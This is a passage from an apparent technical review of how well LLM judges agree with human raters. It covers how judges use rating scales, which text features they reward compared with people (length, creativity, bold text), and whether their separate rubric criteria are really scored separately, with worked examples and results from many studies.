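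Li and colleagues also checked whether each model scored consistently across the three scales, after converting all scores to a range of 0 to 1. If changing the scale only relabelled the same judgments, the intraclass correlation would be close to 1. It averaged 0.958 on MoralChoice but 0.740 on MT-Bench, where it was only 0.479 for Mistral 7B, the smallest model. Some of the shortfall is probably random, since the models ran at a temperature of 1, but there is no second run on the same scale to show how much. The printed MT-Bench prompt also describes a 0–5 scale in detail before adding the range for the current test, which could have affected scores on the other two scales.

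*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) uses a 0–5 scale because recent work found that this scale aligned best with human raters. On this evidence, it is a reasonable default, but a developer who has human scores for the task should test other scales against them.

### 240 judge designs

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 120 judge designs, covering every combination of ten models, three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100). Each design rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity, producing 240 sets of ratings. Between 10 and 15 people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7, so Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted the judges' scores to that range.

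In 67% of the 240 cases, the judge's scores differed from the human ones by a statistically significant amount. Vaugrante and Hagendorff still call the judges reliable, because the offset averaged only 0.11 points in absolute value. The offset exceeded 0.3 points in 7% of cases. With 500 sentences and errors of the size they found, an offset of about 0.05 points, less than 1% of the scale, is enough for significance.

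This argument is fair for averages, since an error of 0.11 points will rarely matter when comparing the typical toxicity of two chatbots. But the mean absolute error on single sentences was much larger, at 0.49 points (0.37 for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity). VADER, an older sentiment classifier based on word lists, had a smaller offset than the judges' average for sentiment (0.05 versus 0.07), but its error on single sentences was 1.18.

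The −3 to 3 scale caused much more trouble than the others. Judges using it to rate toxicity scored 0.31 points too high on average, and 73% of these designs had an offset above 0.2. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that models treat 0 as neutral. A harmless sentence should get a −3, and a judge that gives it a 0 has in effect given it a 4 out of 7. The sentiment results support this explanation. A neutral sentence belongs in the middle of a sentiment scale, and the average offset there was 0.08 points on both −3 to 3 and 1 to 7. Changing only the scale moved the toxicity offset by up to 0.93 points, but the average change was just 0.07 points when the −3 to 3 scale was excluded.

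The finer scales gave slightly smaller errors, at 0.43 points for 0–100 compared with 0.51 for 1–7. Most of this difference comes from rounding. The human averages contain fractions, while a judge on the 1–7 scale had to give whole numbers. Rounding the scores from the finer scale to whole points would raise their error from 0.43 to about 0.49. That may also be why Li and colleagues, who allowed fractions throughout, found no advantage for 0–100.

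The scale also affected which model ranked highest. Claude Haiku 4.5 placed in the top three of ten for sentiment on the two seven-point scales but eighth to tenth when scores ran from 0 to 100. The models were close enough on sentiment that small changes could reorder them, so a ranking from a single scale deserves little trust.

### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers compare people who use a scale differently by asking everyone to rate the same few examples, called anchoring vignettes, and interpreting each person's other ratings relative to these. For LLM judges, the vignettes would be example answers that the panel and the judge both score.

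Suppose the panel rates three such answers 2, 3 and 4, and the judge rates them 3, 4 and 5. If the judge then gives a new answer a 4, it has rated that answer the same as the middle vignette, which corresponds to a 3 from the panel. The method doesn't assume a linear relationship between the two sets of ratings, so it also works when only one boundary differs. Like any correction made afterwards, it can't separate levels that the judge has merged.

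The method assumes that the judge applies the same category boundaries to the vignettes as to everything else it scores, and that the judge and the panel agree on how much the vignettes differ in quality. The second assumption would fail if the judge gave longer text higher scores and the vignettes differed in length.

No published study seems to apply anchoring vignettes to LLM judges under that name. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) comes closest, using answers known to be correct or incorrect to define the two ends of a five-point quality scale. Judges gave correct answers 3.91 on average and incorrect ones 2.32 without seeing the solution, and 4.90 and 1.60 when they could see it. The study sets the ends of the scale from the ratings made with the solution, but its judges rate the experimental answers without it, which strains the first assumption. On a linear scale between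 those ends, correct answers rated without the solution would average only 70% of the way from the incorrect end to the correct end, and incorrect ones 22%.

Other studies try to change how the judge uses the scale, instead of measuring it, by putting scored examples in the judge's prompt. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a version in which the model scores one example itself and then grades with that score in its prompt. This could make the judge more consistent, but it can bring the judge's scores closer to human scores only by luck, because no human score is involved.

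Showing the judge examples with human scores is more promising. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), this improved the judge's agreement with people, while rescaling its scores afterwards gave no reliable improvement with fewer than about 40 human-rated items. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results for toxicity are consistent with this. The average offset fell from 0.21 points with the shortest prompt to 0.12 with the longest, which described every score level and included the most examples. The longest prompts also reduced the problems with the −3 to 3 scale.

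## Rewarding different qualities from the ones people reward

Correcting how a judge uses the scale helps only if its scores depend on the right qualities. Criterion misalignment (a non-zero $\gamma$ in the latent-quality model) can mean that a judge ignores a quality people value, rewards a feature people don't care about, or gives the same qualities different weights than people do.

Suppose a panel scores answers on accuracy (weight 0.6) and clarity (weight 0.4). Judge D ignores accuracy, Judge E also rewards length, and Judge F swaps the panel's two weights. The correlations assume that accuracy, clarity and length vary equally and independently.

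| | Accuracy | Clarity | Length | Correlation with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | |
| Judge D | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Judge E | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.92 |
| Judge F | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.92 |

Judges E and F correlate equally well with the panel, but only Judge E would give an answer a higher score for being padded. Judge D's correlation depends heavily on the sample. If accuracy and clarity correlated at 0.8 in the sample, Judge D would correlate with the panel at 0.93 even though it ignores whether the answers are true.

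You can't tell from $\gamma$ alone which form the misalignment takes; you also need to know people's weights. With $\beta=1$, Judge F's $\gamma$ for accuracy is −0.2, but a judge that completely ignores a quality that people weight at 0.2 also has a $\gamma$ of −0.2 for that quality.

### Regressing the gap on features

The simplest check is to subtract the panel's score from the judge's and see whether the difference grows with some feature of the text. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial for applied linguists, works through an example with length, using simulated data. In the example, 120 learners of English write to a professor to ask for more time. Three people and three LLMs score each message from 0 to 5, and the LLMs use four versions of the prompt. Kishore built a preference for length into the LLM scores only.

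The usual checks miss this preference. The average LLM score correlates with the average human score at 0.88, and the two averages are almost identical. The length probe fits the line

$$\text{judge}_i-\text{panel}_i=a+b\,L_i+e_i$$

where $L_i$ is the length of message $i$ in standard deviations (9.5 words). The slope $b$ is 0.23 points, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.32. A 50-word message therefore gains almost half a point over one of average length (31 words), compared with what people would give it.

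The slope is the difference between two simpler ones:

$$b=r_{\text{judge}}\,s_{\text{judge}}-r_{\text{panel}}\,s_{\text{panel}}$$

Here each $r$ is a correlation with length and each $s$ is a standard deviation. Length correlates at 0.56 with LLM scores and 0.38 with human scores. Based on the tutorial's variances, the standard deviations are about 1.08 for LLM scores and 1.00 for human scores, so LLM scores rise by 0.60 points per standard deviation of length and human scores by 0.38. The difference of 0.22 matches the reported slope apart from rounding.

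As with Judge A, a difference in scale can look like a preference about length. A judge with exactly the panel's preferences would have a slope of 0.19 if its scores were spread 1.5 times as widely as the panel's, and −0.19 if they were spread half as widely.

Comparing only texts with the same human score avoids this, but random error in the human scores can then make a judge seem to favor length when it doesn't. Long messages tend to be better in this example, so a long message is probably a little better than a short one that got the same score from one rater. With a single rater as reliable as the tutorial's, a perfect judge would seem to add about 0.13 points for each standard deviation of length. Averaging three raters' scores would reduce this false effect to about 0.06 points.

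Kishore built the preference into the example, so the example shows only that the probe can find such a preference, whether or not real judges have one. A slope in real data wouldn't prove that length is the cause either, because longer requests usually contain more reasons and apologies.

### Bridge: from probabilities to preferences

Polo and colleagues applied a more elaborate regression, called Bridge, to real ratings. Bridge first has to recover the judge's latent quality from the judge's probabilities of giving each rating.

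Suppose a judge compares answers A and B, and its probabilities of choosing A, a tie and B are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With the first cutoff fixed at 0, the ordered logit gives a latent score of $-\log(0.2/0.8)\approx 1.39$ in favour of B. The probability of A or a tie is 0.5, so the second cutoff must also be 1.39. A second pair with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would have a latent score of 0 and imply the same second cutoff. Real probabilities rarely imply the same cutoff for every pair, so Bridge fits the cutoffs and latent scores by minimising the total absolute difference between the model's probabilities and the judge's.

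The next step is an ordinal regression of the human ratings on the judge's latent score and the features of the answers, using

$$Z^h=\frac{1}{\beta}Z^l-\frac{1}{\beta}\gamma^\top X$$

If the regression coefficients are 0.5 for the judge's latent score and 0.2 for length, then $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=-0.4$ for length. The sign flips because a positive length coefficient means that people rate long answers higher than the judge's score alone would predict.

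To test whether a $\gamma$ differs from zero, Polo and colleagues divide the estimate by its standard error and compare the result with a normal distribution. They test dozens of features at once, so they adjust the p-values with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the significant results.

### What six judges rewarded

Polo and colleagues used human ratings from two sources. In the BigGen Bench data, people used detailed rubrics to score 2,780 answers (four models' answers to 695 prompts from 77 tasks) on five levels. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots, and the researchers drew 5,000 single-turn questions from it. The judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and two models specialised for grading, Selene-1-Mini and Prometheus 2. For the OpenAI models, the researchers read each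 rating's probability directly. The other three judges reasoned before answering, so the researchers estimated the probabilities by counting 50 sampled ratings per item.

The study started with 47 features, from word counts to creativity, and merged the closely correlated ones. This left 31 for BigGen Bench and 37 for Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o-mini, itself one of the judges, scored subjective features such as creativity. The table shows $\gamma$ per standard deviation of each feature. A negative value means that people rewarded the feature more than the judge did.

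| Feature | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Selene-1-Mini | Prometheus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BigGen Bench** | | | | | | |
| Length | −0.39 | −0.83 | −0.43 | −0.78 | −0.44 | −0.74 |
| Creativity and engagement | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Bold text | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| **Chatbot Arena** | | | | | | |
| Length | −0.54 | −2.05 | −1.02 | −1.61 | −1.17 | −1.20 |
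| Creativity and engagement | −0.32 | −1.27 | −0.64 | −1.10 | −0.78 | −0.77 |
| Bold text | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

All six judges favoured shorter answers more than people did on both datasets. For GPT-4.1 on Chatbot Arena, one standard deviation of extra length multiplied the odds of a better rating by $e^{-0.54}$, or about 0.58, compared with what people's preferences would imply. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also gave less credit than people did to creative and engaging answers, and more to bold text. On BigGen Bench, the estimates for creativity and bold text are close to zero, and none is significant.

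Polo and colleagues suggest that the judges value creativity less than Chatbot Arena's users do because the users enjoy playing with the chatbots, whereas the judges weren't told to value it. Only the OpenAI judges lacked that instruction, though. The prompt for the other three told them to consider creativity and novelty where needed, yet they undervalued creativity about as much as the OpenAI judges did, relative to their other estimates. The same prompt told them to value concise answers, which could explain some of their preference for brevity, but the OpenAI judges showed the same preference without that instruction.

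On BigGen Bench, some judges also gave less credit for positive wording, as measured by a word list, in the responses people liked best. Two other sentiment measures gave the opposite result, so it is hard to conclude anything about tone.

The study also split the Chatbot Arena questions into technical and non-technical ones. No gap was significant for technical questions. Polo and colleagues take this as a sign that judges and people differ mainly on subjective material, but note that the smaller samples made gaps harder to detect. The estimates favour the sample-size explanation, since GPT-4.1's length estimate was about as large on technical questions (−0.60) as on the others (−0.55).

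### A problem with the estimates

In Bridge, a judge's latent score is an exact function of people's latent score and the listed features, with no term for the judge's other mistakes, such as overlooking an error in a particular answer. Leaving out this term can make a judge seem to undervalue whatever people value.

Suppose people and a judge both give length a weight of 0.5. Other qualities add a variance of 1 to people's latent score. The judge's latent score includes those qualities too, plus unrelated errors with a variance of 1. Once length is accounted for, half the variance in the judge's score is error, so a regression predicting people's ratings gives that score a coefficient of 0.5. This captures only half of the length effect, so the regression gives length its own coefficient of 0.25 to supply the rest. Bridge would then report a $\gamma$ of −0.5 for length, even though the judge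 gives length the same weight as people do.

The estimates in the table fit this explanation. A less accurate judge's estimates should all be larger, and GPT-4.1-nano's Chatbot Arena estimates are three to four times GPT-4.1's. For all six judges, the creativity estimate is between 0.59 and 0.68 times the length estimate. Polo and colleagues attribute the judges' similar profiles to similar training. But the profiles could also be similar because they all reflect the same human preferences, which each judge's scores capture imperfectly.

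The preference for brevity could still be real, since a real preference would give an estimate with the same sign. Mistakes also can't easily explain the result for bold text, because on their own they would give a positive estimate only if people disliked bold text, other things being equal.

The study's checks couldn't have revealed the problem. In one, GPT-4o-mini generated both the simulated human ratings and the judge's, and Polo and colleagues subtracted a chosen feature from the judge's latent score. Bridge recovered the change exactly, but both sets of ratings came from the same model, so the judge had no errors of its own. In a more realistic check, they told the judge to mark down answers with headers. The estimate was −1.0 for headers but −3.1 for lists. Either the judge penalised lists without being told to, or the regression assigned the penalty to the wrong feature.

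The p-values for the three judges that reasoned first are probably also too small. The theory behind them requires many more sampled ratings per item than there are items, but the study had 50 ratings per item and thousands of items. Polo and colleagues describe their estimates as associations, not causal effects.

### Ranking the influence of each factor

An older approach compares which factors matter most to people and to models. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, introduced a method called PROFILE, which gives each factor a score based on pairs of texts:

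$$\tau_{14}=\frac{C-D}{C+D+T}$$

For length, $C$ counts the pairs in which the rater prefers the longer text, $D$ counts those in which the rater prefers the shorter one, and $T$ counts the ties. If a judge picks the longer of two summaries 60 times, the shorter one 30 times and neither 10 times, length gets a score of 0.3. The method then ranks the factors by score, separately for people and for each model, and correlates the rankings.

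How a model writes is poor evidence of what it rewards as a judge. When models wrote summaries meant to earn scores from 1 to 5, length was by far the strongest factor, at 0.98 for GPT-4o. People cared most about whether a summary kept the original's intent and level of formality. But when GPT-4o judged existing summaries, it ranked the ten factors much as people did, with only 4 of the 45 pairs in a different order (Kendall's tau of 0.82).

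Judges that agree with people about equally often can still rank factors differently. Mixtral and a version of Tulu 2.5 each agreed with people on about 52% of pairs, but Mixtral had 17 pairs of factors out of order and Tulu had 11.

PROFILE considers each factor alone, which makes its scores difficult to interpret causally. Long summaries usually contain more facts, so a judge that rewarded only facts would also get a high score for length. Ranking the factors also discards the sizes of their scores, so a judge could give every factor half the influence that people do and still match their ranking perfectly.

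Oh and colleagues told each of two judges to pay attention to a factor on which it differed from people. Agreement rose from 52.9% to 57.8% for Tulu and from 65.1% to 66.4% for Mixtral, while instructions about a random factor made almost no difference. With 200 pairs per judge, these gains are about ten and three pairs, so they are weak evidence that the rankings had identified the causes of disagreement.

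Newer work compares the size of each feature's influence rather than its rank. *DSArena* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems that analyse data, uses 500 pairs of analyses and nine features of their execution and reports. For each feature, it computes how often people choose the analysis with the advantage, then subtracts the average rate for three LLM judges. This measures people and judges in the same way, but random mistakes pull any selection rate towards 50%, so an unreliable judge will appear less influenced by every feature.

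*JudgeProfile* (2026), which uses an inventory of 87 attributes, found that judges still disagreed about which answer was better even when they agreed on the measured attributes. The judges may have weighted those attributes differently, or they may have considered qualities missing from the inventory.

### Editing one feature at a time

Researchers can test whether a feature causes a judge's score to change by altering only that feature. To test length, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) has a model expand each answer with relevant sentences that add no information and keep the same style. If the judge scores the longer version higher, the edit caused the increase.

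This evidence depends on the edit changing only one quality. Padding makes an answer more repetitive as well as longer, so a judge's lower score may reflect the repetition rather than the length.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) shows why such experiments are useful. In a regression, length and style were the strongest observable predictors of how far two Gemma judges' scores for a text differed. But when the study shortened the 24 texts with the most unusual gaps, keeping every technical claim and number, the gap changed by only 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.15 to 0.21), even though the median text shrank to 69% of its original length. Removing hedging and emphatic language had no detectable effect either.

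Edits can also show that a judge ignores something it should notice. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the conversation and rubric fixed but reversed the response, so the verdict should have reversed too. It did in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. According to the paper, some of the failures may come from ambiguous rubrics or badly constructed responses, so the remaining 62.3% is an upper estimate of how often the judge was at fault.

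An effect on the judge's score is still not criterion misalignment, because people might react to the edit in the same way. That requires both to score both versions:

$$(\text{judge}_{\text{edited}}-\text{judge}_{\text{original}})-(\text{panel}_{\text{edited}}-\text{panel}_{\text{original}})$$

If padding raises the judge's score by 0.3 points and lowers the panel's by 0.1, the misalignment is 0.4 points. If it raises both by 0.3, there is no misalignment. A judge's general severity doesn't affect the result, and random error in the human scores makes it less precise without biasing it. But if a judge has a compressed scale, its scores will change less than people's in response to any quality they both reward.

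### Do judges favour long answers?

An LLM judge can reward length and still reward it less than people do. This explains much of the apparent conflict between Bridge's results and the familiar claim that LLM judges prefer long answers.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of an absolute preference for longer summaries. Four LLMs summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four LLM judges compared the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, but 57% when every summary was held to about a tenth of its article's length.

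After that correction, the winning and losing summaries differed by only about one word on average. A difference that small can hardly explain the remaining preference, so length was probably a proxy for something else, such as which model wrote the summary. The original 74% may also partly reflect content, since a longer summary has room for more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier research that similarly concluded that longer responses win mainly because they contain more information.

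Some LLM judges prefer answers padded with filler, which adds length but no information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured judges' preferences between original and padded answers, with positive scores meaning that a judge preferred the padded version. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.24, but GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version at −0.12. All five judges chose complete answers over truncated ones at least 88% of the time.

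These results don't measure whether LLM judges prefer long answers more than people do, and people may like them too. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier research in which human evaluators also rated longer summaries higher.

Polo and colleagues contrast their finding with that of Dubois and colleagues (2024), whose version of the AlpacaEval benchmark corrects for length. Polo's team repeated their analysis with GPT-4-Turbo, AlpacaEval's main judge, and again found that it favoured short answers more than people did, with estimates of −0.49 on BigGen Bench and −0.90 on Chatbot Arena. They suspect that the two studies disagree because they compared individual answers, while Dubois and colleagues compared whole systems.

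That is plausible, because a longer answer to a particular question may be better for being more complete, while a chatbot that is long-winded about everything may be no better than its rivals. But when individual answers are compared, a judge's unrelated mistakes can also look like a preference for brevity. Some judges' preference for longer answers is therefore well established, but whether it is stronger or weaker than people's remains uncertain. The tutorial's 0.23 points can't settle this, because its author chose the direction in advance.

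### Giving the judge more detailed criteria

An obvious way to correct a judge that rewards the wrong qualities is to describe the right ones more fully. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2025) tested this on eight datasets with 34 criteria. The judges received a request to rate quality in general, the name of a criterion such as "coherence", or a full rubric that defined the criterion and usually described each score. The table gives the average correlation with human ratings.

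| Judge | General quality | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion raised the correlation by 0.037 on average across these models, and the full rubric added another 0.017. GPT-4-Turbo gained almost nothing from the full rubric. Murugadoss and colleagues conclude that it had already largely learned what the criteria meant. But its correlation with human ratings was still below 0.5, which left much room for improvement unless most of the disagreement was noise in those ratings.

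The averages also hide large changes in both directions. The full rubric raised the correlation for harmlessness from 0.75 to 0.93 but lowered it for insightfulness from 0.44 to 0.34. It helped most with criteria about how engaging a text is, whose names alone leave more room for interpretation. On one collection of stories, for example, the average correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.34.

The study also scored texts without giving the model any instructions, using only perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the wording is to a model. For criteria about the quality of the writing, perplexity correlated with human ratings at 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompted judges. This is consistent with judges rewarding text that resembles what they would have written, but doesn't show that they do, because fluent writing is also more predictable.

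These models are old, and a correlation can stay the same even if a rubric changes many individual scores. The results therefore suggest only that a longer rubric doesn't guarantee closer agreement about what matters.

### Summaries that are easy for people and hard for judges

Differences in criteria may also show up in which texts are hard to rate. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* compared eight human raters with 17 small open-weight judges on 1,600 news summaries. It found little relation between which summaries were hard for humans and which were hard for LLMs, and also broke its results down by criterion. A summary counted as hard on a criterion if its ratings were further from the fitted model's predictions than the median for that group of raters, human or LLM.

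| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

The judges did worst on consistency, which requires checking each claim against the article. The gap remained when the study compared only the three expert raters with judges of at least 7 billion parameters. This could mean the judges, like Judge D, gave too little weight to factual accuracy.

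High difficulty can reflect disagreement or confusion, but it can also reflect a clear verdict that doesn't match the summary's overall quality. The model gives each summary a single quality value for all four criteria, so if a summary is well written but false, its consistency ratings will be far below the model's prediction even when every judge agrees on them.

Of the 6,400 combinations of summary and criterion, 1,494 were easy for people and hard for the judges. If human and LLM difficulty were unrelated, we would expect about 1,600 such cases. The number of these cases therefore needs no special explanation, although some individual cases may have one.

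Features of the text predicted them only modestly. A classifier using word patterns, length, numbers, negations and other features scored an area under the ROC curve of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did best on relevance, at 0.72, where heavily compressed summaries were more likely to be easy for people and hard for the judges. For consistency, the number of digits was among the most useful predictors, which fits the idea that small models struggle to check facts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had even less success with six general text features. The only significant association was that human coders disagreed more about longer texts.

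## Whether the separate criteria of a rubric are scored separately

Many rubrics ask for a separate score on each criterion. A judge might give a summary a 4 for coherence, a 5 for fluency and a 3 for relevance. A developer would use those scores to decide what to fix, but all three could reflect one overall impression, with small variations. Even then, the judge's scores can correlate well with human scores on every criterion, because texts that are good in one respect tend to be good in others.

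### Crossing criteria with raters

The standard test of whether a judge scores criteria separately is the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Campbell and Fiske introduced in psychology in 1959. It compares the judge's scores on each criterion with human scores on every criterion. For example, the judge's coherence scores should agree more with human coherence scores than with human fluency scores.

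In a made-up example, people's coherence and relevance scores correlate at 0.6, and both correlate at 0.4 with their fluency scores. Judge G gives each criterion its human score plus some random error. Judge H gives every criterion the average of the three human scores, plus some random error.

| | Human coherence | Human fluency | Human relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge G:** coherence | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
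| fluency | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| relevance | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| **Judge H:** coherence | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| fluency | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| relevance | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Most validation studies would report only the correlations between matching criteria, which average 0.60 for both judges. Judge G passes the fuller test because each matching correlation is the highest in its row and column. Judge H fails because its fluency score agrees better with human coherence than with human fluency, and its three rows are identical. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, research on LLM judges has focused on whether their scores agree with human scores, and much less on whether they measure the intended quality.

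Comparisons along a row can be unfair to a judge if people score some criteria less reliably than others. Suppose real fluency and real coherence correlate at 0.8, and people score fluency with a reliability of 0.5 and coherence with a reliability of 0.9. A perfect fluency judge's scores would then correlate at 0.71 with human fluency scores and 0.76 with human coherence scores. Comparisons down a column avoid this problem because they use the same human scores, but they depend on how noisy each of the judge's own scores is.

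### Judges that mixed up criteria

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, compared GPT-3.5's scores for the SummEval news summaries with human scores. GPT-3.5's scores on one criterion sometimes correlated better with human scores on another criterion than with human scores on the same one, as happened with fluency and relevance. Its scores on different criteria also correlated with one another more strongly than the human scores did.

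Unreliable human scores could explain the row pattern, but the study also included an experiment that avoids this problem. GPT-4 edited 1,000 texts in 18 ways, each designed to damage one quality and leave unrelated qualities unchanged. Forty annotators judged a sample of the edits and, when given detailed definitions of the criteria, agreed with the intended effects 94.4% of the time. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average score fell after four of the 18 types of edit.

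| Edit | Grammar | Coherence | No contradictions | No unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| Unsupported details added | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 2.17 |
| Facts contradicted | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 3.41 |
| Sentences reordered | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Contradicting the source lowered the grammar score by 2.78 points, although a false sentence can be grammatical. Spelling mistakes had a more selective effect. Reordering the sentences should have lowered the coherence score, but it hardly changed any score.

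GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering its score for the damaged quality but worse at keeping its scores for the other qualities unchanged. Telling the judges to consider only the stated criterion helped only slightly and inconsistently. The same pattern appeared when the prompt contained no criterion, so Hu and colleagues attribute it to a default way of evaluating text rather than to unclear definitions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are both long out of date.

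In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) found a milder problem in newer models. They used 140 essays, nearly all by learners of English, that trained raters had scored overall and on ten aspects such as accuracy and logicality. GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B scored each aspect in a separate prompt. When asked only for an overall score, a model could give one that correlated with the human scores for an aspect about as well as its own score for that aspect did. A high correlation with human logicality scores is therefore little evidence that a model has assessed logic.

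They instead look for the aspects on which a learner did better or worse than that learner's own average, which removes the effect of overall proficiency. In the made-up example, subtracting each text's average across the three criteria would leave Judge H with only random error, so its deviations would have no correlation with people's. Judge G's would correlate at 0.46 for coherence and relevance and 0.52 for fluency. On the real essays, the LLMs tended to identify relative weaknesses better than a single human rater did, but relative strengths less well. The LLMs therefore distinguish the aspects to some degree, which the usual correlations couldn't show.

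### Why correlated sub-scores prove little

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) checked whether the sub-scores of four LLM judges move together, without comparing them with human scores. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot questions. The judges compared each answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, and Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges were in effect scoring far fewer than five separate criteria.

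*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found a more limited collapse in 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. It used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that could explain the correlations among many measured ones. Correctness, completeness and style depended strongly on one factor, with loadings of about 0.8, but conciseness and safety had loadings near zero.

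These analyses include no human scores on the five criteria, so they can't show whether the judges confuse qualities that people distinguish. A correct answer to a hard question is often also complete and well presented, so people's scores might be almost as closely correlated. Raw correlations can also be misleading, as they are for judges G and H. Judge H's three scores correlate with one another at 0.56, within the range of 0.4 to 0.6 for the human scores, although they all measure the same thing. Judge G's scores correlate at 0.14 to 0.22 because random error weakens the correlations.

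Feuer and colleagues also tested how well the five criterion scores predicted each judge's overall verdict. The scores explained 74% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only about 10% in those of DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. The DeepSeek result is hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation of the collapse, that the judge forms an overall verdict and copies it into every criterion, because the criterion scores would then have predicted the verdict well.

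### Residual halo

Halo is the effect of a rater's overall impression pulling separate scores together. Measuring it requires removing the part of the correlation between scores that comes from real quality. Sunkavalli did this in his audit of 12 essay judges by using residuals, where a residual is the actual score minus the score that the many-facet Rasch model predicts for an essay of that estimated quality. Residual halo is the average correlation between a rater's residuals on different criteria.

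For example, suppose the model predicts 120 points on each of the five Portuguese criteria and a judge gives 160 on all of them, so every residual is +40. If the judge often scores all five above the prediction or all five below it, its residuals correlate and its halo is high. If it instead gives 160 for grammar and 80 for argument, the residuals are +40 and −40, which lowers the halo.

The raw correlations between the judges' sub-scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. The human scores for the same essays correlated at 0.64, so we would have learned little from the raw figures. The table compares the residual halo of judges and people, first on different tests and then on the same English essays.

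| | LLM judges | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Judges on Portuguese essays, people on English ones | 0.15 to 0.49 (mean 0.26) | 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7; 0.26 on set 8 |
| Same essays, set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays, set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In Sunkavalli's preregistered comparison across different tests, the judges' halo exceeded people's by 0.116, just above his threshold of 0.10. But the tests differed in language, criteria and essays, so he later had 11 judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters. The result reversed. No judge had more halo than the more affected human rater on either set, and only two judges, both on set 8, had more than the less affected one.

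He finds no credible evidence of excess halo in the judges, but he doesn't claim that they have less halo than people. He ran the check only after seeing the first result, in response to a reviewer, and admits that he might not have run it if the first result had been negative.

Another reason not to read the reversal as a win for the judges is that most of it came from the human figures, which rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 although the human scores hadn't changed. The first figures came from a model fitted to the human raters alone, and the second from one fitted to the judges and the human raters together.

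As a simplified example, suppose each rater's scores on four traits combine the essay's quality, that rater's own overall opinion of the essay, and a separate error on each trait, and that the opinions and errors have equal variance. If two raters determine the estimated quality, a rater's residuals on different traits correlate at about 0.27. If 13 do, the correlation is about 0.47, because each rater's own opinion has less influence on the estimate. If the 11 judges also share opinions that people don't, the estimated quality will move toward the judges' opinions, and the human raters will seem to have more halo than they do.

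### One call for each criterion

The usual advice is to ask the judge to score each criterion separately, without its other scores in the prompt. Sunkavalli tested this on 125 of the Portuguese essays with six of the cheaper judges. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved.

This large reduction doesn't prove that the separate scores are more accurate. Random variation in a single call can raise or lower all five scores together, which counts as halo. Using five separate calls makes these errors independent, which lowers the measured halo even if each score is as far from the human score as before. A crossed matrix for each method would show whether the scores had become better measures of their own criteria.

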